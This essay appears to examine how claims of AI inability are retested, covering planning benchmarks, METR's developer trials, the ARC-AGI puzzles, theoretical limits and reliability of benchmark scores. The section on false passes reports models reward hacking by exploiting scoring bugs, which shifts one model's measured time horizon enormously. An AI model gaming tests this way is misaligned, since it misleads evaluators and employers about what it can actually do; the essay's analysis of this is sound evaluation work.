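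Valmeekam and colleagues kept the claim that LLMs can't plan by classing o1 as a "large reasoning model" instead. That is defensible, because they had argued that models which answer straight away could only retrieve approximate solutions, and o1 works differently. But most people outside the field would call o1 a language model. A manager who read "LLMs still can't plan" in 2024 and ruled out AI for a scheduling job would have applied a claim about one way of building AI products to all of them.

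The next retest used much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight kinds of puzzle from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems of each kind. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

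| Solver | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues ran the old and new models on the same problems, so luck in the choice of problems can't explain the rise. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps. A system that had a 1% chance of error at each step and never repaired its errors would almost never produce a valid plan that long.

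The general claim that language models can't plan has proved false, but planning programs remain better at some things. Scorpion Maidu, which runs on a single processor, solved all 45 problems about scheduling a lift and 31 of the 45 about planetary rovers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 and 16. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional programs still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest possible plan, which is harder than finding any plan that works. The researchers scored only whether a model found a valid plan, so their results don't show whether newer models have got better at recognising impossible problems.

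### The bet on composing images

In 2022, image generators could draw almost any object well, but they mixed up the relations between objects. Asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, they might put the key in her hand. Some critics thought this showed that the models had no real grasp of sentence structure, and that making them larger would not fix this. Alexander thought the problem would soon pass, and he bet a reader named Vitor that it would be gone by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, each with several details to get right. A generator would have ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was entirely correct.

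Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, with pictures from Google's Imagen. He had judged the pictures himself, and he had changed the people in the prompts to robots because Google did not let Imagen draw humans. Readers disputed several of the details, and he withdrew the claim. A supporter of AI can therefore misread a test just as a sceptic can. Keeping the agreed prompts and having someone without a stake in the result judge the pictures would have fixed both problems.

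In 2025 he declared victory again, this time with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers of Astral Codex Ten mostly accepted the claim, but they kept arguing about a celebratory picture of a fox. The fox had a raven on its shoulder, as he had asked, but the shoulder was not properly attached to the fox, and one reader thought the raven's key looked glued to its beak.

One reader tried altered versions of prompts that Marcus had criticised. The image generator correctly placed a purple sphere on a red block on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby, and drew a horse riding a cowboy. It made many mistakes with a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. Clocks and watches in its pictures tended to show ten past ten. When the reader asked for the watch as a line drawing in code, the hands were still wrong but no longer pointed to ten past ten, and Anthropic's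 Claude got the same drawing almost right. These informal trials by one person suggest that the remaining errors came more from tendencies in how the generator draws than from a failure to represent the request. The original complaint, that generators can't keep track of which object goes where, no longer describes them well.

### METR's developer trial

The most widely cited evidence that AI did not help skilled workers comes from an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large public software projects and had done so for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and for each task a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with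 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The result was the percentage change in average working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

AI increased completion time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The trial therefore also retested a claim of ability, and the claim that AI would save these programmers time failed.

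Becker and colleagues drew a much narrower conclusion from their result than the one people often cite it for, that AI does not make programmers faster. They studied experts working on code they knew extremely well, in projects with high standards, and more than half of the programmers had never used Cursor. They warned that better prompts or scaffolds might already change the result, and that later models might speed up developers in the same setting.

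METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated a change of −18% for the returning group (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new group (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. But the returning group's estimate is 37 percentage points below the first trial's +19%. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

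METR nevertheless considers the new data unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because the coin toss might have made them work without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose all of a programmer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 40% on half of them and does nothing for the other half. The true saving is 20%. If she withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be only about 13%.

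METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are weak evidence of how much larger. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), TFD reanalysed the published data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 25% for the programmer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped those who gained most. These assumptions raised the overall speedup to about 20%, though TFD stresses that no calculation can truly correct for uncollected data.

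People soon oversimplified the follow-up too. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains of posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity gain. The follow-up suggests only that AI tools probably no longer slowed these programmers down by late 2025, and the size of any gain is unknown.

Asking people directly doesn't settle the matter. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them about three times as fast. They said it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value can rise less than speed when people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who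 used the best internal model estimated their productivity at around 12 times its normal level. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those estimates very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought.

### Whether developers trained on the published failures

Marcus's objection is serious. Once a critic publishes a failure, the example and its correct answer spread across the internet and may end up in the next model's training data. A developer could also fix that failure on purpose. Either way, the new model's success on that example would be a false pass.

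Memorised answers can't explain the planning results, because Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems whose solutions weren't available to learn. GPT-5 solved 185 more of the ordinary problems than GPT-4.1 did, and 152 more of the disguised ones, so removing every familiar word reduced its lead by less than a fifth. Memorised answers can't explain the results of METR's second experiment either, because the programmers brought new tasks from their own projects.

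A model may still have practised the same kind of puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight disguised puzzles from their structure, including Blocksworld, but never recognised the other four. If familiarity explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its score much more on the puzzles it did not recognise. Its total fell by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 on the four puzzles it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it didn't. This is strong evidence against the idea that Gemini merely recalled known puzzles, though all eight types come from a public competition and Gemini's developers may have trained it on planning more generally.

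The objection is stronger against earlier results. The fall in o1-preview's score from 97.8% to 37.3% shows that much of its success depended on familiar words. It scored 52.8% with the old disguise and 37.3% with the new one. Some of that difference may come from having seen the old disguise, although the new puzzles also used a different format. The prompts on Marcus's lists are short, famous and widely discussed, so a correct answer today is almost no evidence of general reasoning. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the same problem in a much larger test.

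How much this matters depends on the claim. If a developer hears that its model gets van purchases wrong and trains it on thousands of tax returns that include vans, the accountant will get correct returns, and how the model learned to do them needn't concern her. But if it learned only the published example, it will fail on a lorry. Someone testing general reasoning has to be stricter, which is why the designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles keep some of them private. In either case, the tester can write new versions of the failed task and try the old and new models on both the original and the new versions. If the new model's lead disappears on the new versions, it has probably memorised the original.

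### Which claims people remember

Three of these four claims have largely been overturned, and the fourth is in doubt. We can't infer from this that three-quarters of all such claims will be overturned, because people retell a claim of inability when a later model succeeds at the task but seldom write about a test that AI failed in 2022 and failed again in 2026.

Suppose critics made 1,000 claims of inability, and later models overturned 300 of them. If people retell half of the overturned claims but only one in twenty of the others, a reader will come across 150 overturned claims and 35 others. The reader would then think 81% of the claims were wrong, when the true figure is 30%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown because no full count of such claims exists.

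Claims about short tasks with checkable answers get retested often because the tests are easy to run. Anyone can try a text puzzle on a new model in an afternoon. These are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train their models. Claims about long, messy or physical work get retested less. METR needed 57 programmers and several months to repeat its trial, and the result was still unclear. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects, is one of the few attempts to retest such claims regularly.

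A proper count would start with claims that researchers wrote down before anyone knew the outcome, each with a test and a scoring rule. Researchers would run every test on each new generation of models and publish both the failures and the passes. The 18,574 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor collected could be a starting point, though repeating even a few hundred of the experiments would be expensive. Public bets help in a small way because both sides must commit early. Marcus has a bet, running to the end of 2027, on whether AI can produce such things as a Pulitzer-worthy book or a Nobel-worthy discovery.

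### Forecasts of automation that came too early

Some inabilities have lasted much longer than experts predicted. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

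Software can now match radiologists at spotting certain conditions on certain kinds of scan. A radiologist also has to notice anything else on the scan, compare it with the patient's history, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the report. A test on one condition covers only a small part of that job. Hinton's forecast went wrong at least partly because he inferred from a narrow ability that software could do the whole job.

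Forecasts about self-driving cars failed for a different reason. In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. Cars could already handle most roads on most days, and a car that fails one journey in a thousand can still give an impressive demonstration, but the standard for driving without supervision is extremely high. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. The rule of three implies that a company would need well over 200 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe.

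In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program, because the driver has to take in so much at once. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven on public roads in California, with a person behind the wheel in case of trouble. In 2020, its sister company Waymo opened a service with no one in the driver's seat to the general public, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Someone who said in 2010 that computers couldn't drive would have been wrong about supervised test drives, but right about public driverless taxis for another ten years.

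## What would show a lasting limit

Between 2010 and 2020, nobody could tell from the failures alone whether public driverless taxis were impossible or just difficult. Either could produce a long run of failures, so a sceptic needs evidence that would look different if developers just hadn't solved the problem yet.

No test can show that AI systems will never do a task, so "a lasting limit" here means that no AI system will do the task in, say, the next twenty years, whatever training method its developers try.

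### Weighing a limit against a task not yet reached

Let L be the probability, before any testing, that a lasting limit exists, and h the chance that each new model generation succeeds if there is no limit. With a limit, every generation fails. Without one, k generations in a row fail with probability (1 − h)^k. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a limit after k failed generations:

L / (L + (1 − L)(1 − h)^k)

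Suppose L is 20% and h is 30%. Out of 1,000 such tasks, 200 have a lasting limit. After five generations, models still fail at all 200 of these and at about 134 of the other 800, so a task that is still unsolved has a lasting limit with probability 200/334, or about 60%. The next table keeps L at 20% and varies h.

| Chance of success per generation, if there is no limit | Probability of a limit after 1 failure | After 5 | After 10 |
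|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 24% | 29% |
| 10% | 22% | 30% | 42% |
| 30% | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 89% | over 99% |

Failure by ten generations of models would be a very bad sign if the task were a tax return that models already get nearly right, but it would mean little for a conjecture that has defeated mathematicians for a century, because success was always unlikely.

People rarely know h, and using an average in the formula overstates the evidence for a limit. Suppose h is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. Using the average, 27.5%, gives an 86% probability of a limit after ten failures. But ten failures also suggest that h is 5% rather than 50%. The correct calculation averages the probability of ten failures under each value of h, and gives a 45% probability of a limit.

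The formula also treats generations as independent tests, although most of them share a training method. Like repeated runs of one test setup, repeated failures of one method provide less evidence than failures of different methods. Suppose that, even without a lasting limit, there is a 50% chance that the current method can never do the task and only a different one could. If the current method can do it, each generation still has its 30% chance. Five failures then raise the probability of a limit from 20% to 30%, not 60%, and further failures with the same method can never raise it above 33%. If a second method fails just as persistently, the probability rises to 50%, and a third takes it to 67%, provided the methods have unrelated weaknesses.

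### The ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a hard case for the view that AI soon overcomes every failure. AI scores on the first version stayed low for years. Its designer, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a theory in 2019 that explained why. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official scores come from hidden puzzles, so memorised answers should not help. Two people who tried the original hidden set scored 97% and 98%.

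Two harder versions have followed, and their periods of low scores were much shorter.

| Version | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | Over four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | Nine months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Under six months |

The 20% came from a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-3 scored 0%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best competition score had risen only to 33% by early 2024. Over the same period, developers had scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold (base models are language models that answer without reasoning or adapting first). *ARC Prize 2024* describes the poor results at the start of that year as "clear evidence of the conceptual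 limitations" holding back progress towards general intelligence.

The plateau in scores ended within months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This system scored 43%, while GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly. Other teams used test-time training, which trains a model a little further on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. The best of these teams reached 55.5%.

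In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions, called this a genuine breakthrough in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training, so the effect of the training is unknown.

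ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 3.0% and said that scores below 5% were probably noise. Nine months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, but practice on similar puzzles may account for part of the rise. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation suspects that developers trained their models on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat this millions of times.

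The third version consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. A model's score for each level it completes depends on how many moves it needs:

level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25% on that level. The score is capped slightly above the human level, and later levels count more. If a model finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as the baseline, it would score 6.7%. The best score at release, 0.50% by Claude Opus 4.6, was less than a tenth of that.

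The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score at about 48% on the public games.

OpenAI also found that the official test software was lowering its models' scores. The software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to gain from finding a fault, but the foundation has since added a second test condition that lets models use their developers' memory features.

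GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% in the standard condition and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Only the 62.7% can be fairly compared with the scores of other developers' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard condition. The standard run cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

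### What the flat years showed

Suppose someone in mid-2024 had put the probability of a lasting limit at 20% before seeing results. GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had all done badly. If h was 30% and the four models were independent tests, their failures would raise the probability to 51%. Allowing for the 50% chance that models trained by the same method shared a weakness, it would rise only to 29%. The lower figure was the better estimate, since all four had learned mainly by predicting text and the models that later succeeded did something else before answering.

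The flat stretch was good evidence of a narrower limit: larger base models would not solve the puzzles by themselves. Chollet's explanation was that a base model retrieves and applies patterns from its training but cannot recombine them into a new procedure for an unfamiliar problem. This seems to have held up. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of March 2026 do poorly on the first version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on that version by repeatedly refining its answer. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored zero, so size was not the main obstacle.

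But the low scores did not rule out language models as part of a solution. A different way of using GPT-4o, an existing model, raised its score from 5% to 43%. The low scores were also an imperfect measure of abstract reasoning, since the entries in the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search.

ARC Prize also predicted a lasting difference between people and machines. Before releasing the third version, it expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that its prediction was wrong, although it still holds for brute-force methods.

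The newer versions' low starting scores are also weak evidence of a limit because the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks any more. The foundation does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

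### Fixed depth and written steps

Some arguments for a limit are based on how a model works and, if sound, justify a higher value of L before any testing. The most rigorous ones concern the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a vast number of calculations at once, but it can't start until the previous layer has finished. A model with 100 layers therefore produces each token in about 100 successive stages, however long the question is.

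The obvious way to find the final order of five different cups in a row after 1,000 swaps is to make the swaps one after another. In 2023, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of stages can solve, however long the input. Most specialists believe that tracking five cups through arbitrarily many swaps is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every such transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps will fail once the list of swaps is long enough.

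Writing out the steps removes this obstacle. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it needs only the latest order and the next swap to continue, so it does 1,000 short calculations instead of one long one. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in later work that a transformer can solve such tracking problems if the number of steps it may write grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical computing.

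A tester can't predict from either result what a particular model will do. The first doesn't specify a list length at which today's models must fail, and a deeper network can handle a longer list. The second shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Reasoning models still made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi when they wrote out their moves.

Switching off a model's reasoning mode doesn't necessarily remove written steps either. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard condition, where it could carry notes from one move to the next. The theory supports a claim only about models that answer immediately, and those are a small part of what people mean by AI.

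### LeCun on prediction and the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system that writes one token at a time will tend to drift away from a correct answer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that later tokens couldn't correct, only 0.7% of 5,000-token answers would be right.

This is the weaker part of his case because, as on other long tasks, models can notice and repair many of their mistakes.

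LeCun's stronger argument is that a system must predict the consequences of actions in order to plan, and that text contains too little of the information this requires. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received in training. One reply is that most of what a child sees is repetitive, and that people born blind still learn to reason about objects. Developers also now train models on images and video.

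LeCun made this argument testable in 2022 by saying that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence against the broad form of his claim. The notes recorded objects, rules and planned moves in games that Astra had to work out for itself, and ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. But the games are flat and respond the same way every time, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the same methods could produce a robot that can clear a kitchen table, where LeCun's argument is still plausible.

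### Marcus on rules and familiar examples

Gary Marcus made his main argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), long before his lists of questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He described a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from only even examples, which all end in 0. When given 1111, it produced 1110. A person would have inferred the rule "copy every digit". Marcus concluded that such networks generalise well among cases like their training examples but do not reliably learn rules that apply to any value. This is a good argument because we can use it to predict where a network will fail.

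That network failed because its last digit had its own connections, which had never been trained to produce a 1. A transformer, by contrast, uses the same parameters at every position and can copy strings it has never seen. Recent models' success on planning puzzles with random names is also hard to explain if the models have learned no general rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* raises a modern version of the worry that is harder to answer. It argues that reasoning models work well only where the base model already knows the field and something can check the answers exactly, whereas people can reason in fields they know little about. That fits the fast progress in programming and the weaker results on tasks that depend on judgement. But the argument is partly about how much work each new field takes. If a developer can collect examples and build a checker for each one, the models will acquire one ability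 after another, even if they never learn as efficiently as people do. A limit would last only in fields where nobody can both collect the examples and build the checker.

Marcus also recommends combining networks with conventional programs that follow explicit rules. When Astra could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and search programs for the games. He could reasonably count this as support for his recommendation, but it also means that a limit on the network alone doesn't necessarily limit a system that can run code.

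### Fodor on benchmark scores

In *Line Goes Up?*, James Fodor (2025) questions whether higher benchmark scores show greater general ability at all. He argues that because developers aim at benchmarks, the scores stop being a fair sample of the ability people care about. He compares this to coaching someone for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of other performance. On one set of physics questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 65% on published questions to 26% on newly generated ones. On simple stories about people with false beliefs, it scored nearly 100% on some versions and zero on others.

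These are good reasons to distrust a high score by itself, as the signs of practice on ARC-AGI-2 also suggest, but they are weaker evidence of a lasting limit. A model that succeeds on some versions of a task and fails on others is unreliable, and later training may make it more reliable. Fodor also cites a study in which irrelevant details in arithmetic problems lowered some models' accuracy by as much as 65 percentage points. The drop was only 17 points for o1-preview, which was trained with a new method. Trick questions chosen to make models fail are no fairer a sample of ability than the benchmarks he criticises.

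Fodor also doubts that problems with numerical answers can show mathematical understanding, since a model might guess the number by a superficial method. Proofs avoid this objection. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. If the proof is correct, the model can't have copied it from its training data. A correct proof would answer Fodor for one kind of mathematics, but it wouldn't show that good scores elsewhere carry over to ordinary work.

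### Tasks that no system could do

Some failures will last because the necessary information doesn't exist or the system has no access to it. Suppose a shop's ledger shows $240 spent at a hardware store. The owner may have bought shelves for the shop or for her kitchen, but she kept no receipt and can't remember which. If 70% of such purchases are for the business, an AI system that always guesses "business" will be right 70% of the time. Neither a later model nor an accountant could do better from the ledger alone. Similarly, no system can reliably predict the next toss of a fair coin.

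A tester can recognise this kind of limit by giving a qualified person the same information. If she also fails, the cause is missing information. If the system succeeds once it has the receipt, it already had the ability.

Human failure doesn't quite prove that the information is missing, though. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a network could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors hadn't known was possible. Showing that the information doesn't exist requires an argument about how the data was produced, as there is for a fair coin.

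Another kind of limit is mathematical. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A system can still answer correctly in many individual cases, so the theorem doesn't rule out an AI finding the infinite loop in an accountant's spreadsheet. An impossibility proof like this one limits AI on a practical task only if the task requires the general solution.

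### A standard for strong claims of inability

The ways in which earlier claims went wrong suggest what a strong claim of inability needs.

| Requirement | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Researchers fix the task and the scoring in advance. | A critic picks the cases that a model happened to fail. |
| Several generations fail, including models trained in substantially different ways. | One method's weakness looks like a limit on all AI. |
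| Testers make a strong effort at elicitation. | A poor prompt, scaffold or budget hides the ability. |
| Partial success does not rise from one generation to the next. | Steady progress stays hidden until the whole task succeeds. |
| Models still fail after developers train them on the task. | A lack of practice looks like an inability to learn. |
| Qualified people pass under the same conditions. | A faulty test or missing information causes the failure. |
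| An explanation predicts which variants models will fail and which they will pass. | A vague claim survives whatever the results are. |

Training on the task is a severe test of a lasting limit, because it lets the developer build the ability in. If the trained model succeeds, the earlier model may have lacked the ability, but there is no lasting limit. Testers still have to use cases that were not in the training data.

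The last requirement separates Chollet's argument from the complaint that AI "doesn't really understand". He predicted that larger base models would keep failing and that systems which could adapt to each puzzle would do better, and either prediction could have proved false. Similarly, the theory of fixed-depth transformers predicts that models tracking the cups will fail on long lists when they answer immediately and do much better when they write down each step. If they failed equally often both ways, the cause would have to be something other than fixed depth.

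In early 2024, the claim that language models could not solve ARC-AGI-1 met several of these requirements. The puzzles were fixed, people could solve them, and there was an explanation for why models failed. But the models that had failed shared a training method, elicitation had been weak, and few teams had tried training a model on each puzzle. Changes in these three areas overturned the claim within the year.

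### A current claim about legal work

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic work tasks from 11 fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, so someone could easily conclude that AI can't do substantial legal work.

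The evidence for that claim is strongest on elicitation. Agents had up to eight hours per task and, where possible, ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code or Codex. This is far better than a single request in a chat window, but it isn't the same as a serious attempt to build a system for lawyers.

The law result does poorly on the other requirements. SemiAnalysis fixed the tasks beforehand, but a reader who singles out law does so after seeing the results, and one of 11 fields has to come last. The models come from several companies, but the leading ones belong to one generation and share much of their training method. A score of zero completed tasks also doesn't distinguish an agent that got nine parts out of ten right from one that got none, so nobody can tell from it whether partial success is rising.

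Tamindir gives no score for human lawyers, so an unreasonable marking scheme would explain the models' failures as well as a lack of ability would. The results also don't show whether models would still fail after training on similar tasks. That may soon become clearer, because the start-ups that wrote the test sell training data to AI companies.

Difficulty with searching may partly explain the failures. In finance, where only one model scored above zero, agents had to search thousands of files for what they needed. If searching is also the obstacle in law, agents should do much better when given the relevant documents at the start. If they still fail, the problem is more likely to be the legal reasoning or the marking.

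Even if the zero is a real failure, only one generation has failed. If we start from the 20% prior and assume that each generation would have a 30% chance of success without a lasting limit, one failure raises the probability of a lasting limit to 26%. SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months. If lawyers pass the same tasks while several differently trained generations fail, even with the right documents and relevant practice, the case for a lasting limit will be much stronger.

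## From passing tests to doing paid work

If a later model passed the legal tests that every model failed in November 2026, a law firm could no longer say that AI is unable to do such work. But the firm still couldn't safely hand over a client's case, because clients pay for work that is right nearly every time, and their affairs aren't arranged to suit the software. The firm would also have to check that the model had passed by doing what the tests were meant to measure.

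### False passes

Memorised answers are hard to rule out. Training data may contain close paraphrases of test questions as well as the questions themselves, according to Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). An agent with web access may also be able to look up the answer. For example, GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, includes a task that asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future. A model that takes the test in 2026 can look up what happened. About 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

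A model can also cheat by getting a high score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails in 20 and passes by cheating in the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. With β set to 1, METR's formula converts these rates to time horizons of about 7, 20 and 40 hours.

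None of the three rules is clearly right. A tester who discards the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, but it may cheat mainly where it can't find an honest solution. Counting them as failures can be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if the shortcut had been closed. It is best to close the shortcut and rerun the test. Until then, an employer should rely on the lowest figure, especially since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

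Lenient scoring also produces false passes. A medical quiz that doesn't penalise wrong answers rewards a model for always guessing, which would be bad practice in a clinic. Automated software tests can accept code that the project's maintainers would reject.

Lenient grading inflates scores most when real success is rare. Suppose a grader accepts all good work and 10% of bad work. A system that really succeeds 90% of the time will score 91%, but one that succeeds 5% of the time will score 14.5%, nearly three times its true rate.

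### Succeeding every time

Even if every pass is genuine, a headline score can hide how often the system fails. If a system succeeds in 80% of independent attempts, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.97% of the time, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A developer could truthfully advertise the first figure, but an accountant who files five tax returns prepared by the system without checking them would care about the second.

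| Success rate per attempt | All 5 succeed | All 20 succeed | All 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Some developers now publish this stricter kind of score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra correctly answered 62.5% of questions on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. Astra's accuracy across all individual attempts could then be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

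The difference matters to anyone who has to check the work. In the first case, the failures are confined to certain questions, which a user might learn to recognise. In the second, the model could give a wrong answer to any one of more than a third of the questions, but running it several times would expose most of the errors.

A run of successes supports a lower limit on the success rate, by the same reasoning that turns a run of failures into an upper limit. If all n attempts succeed, the 95% lower limit is:

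p = 0.05^(1/n)

Ten correct tax returns in a row, each for a different company, support a success rate of at least 74%, and twenty support a rate of at least 86%.

### The Remote Labor Index

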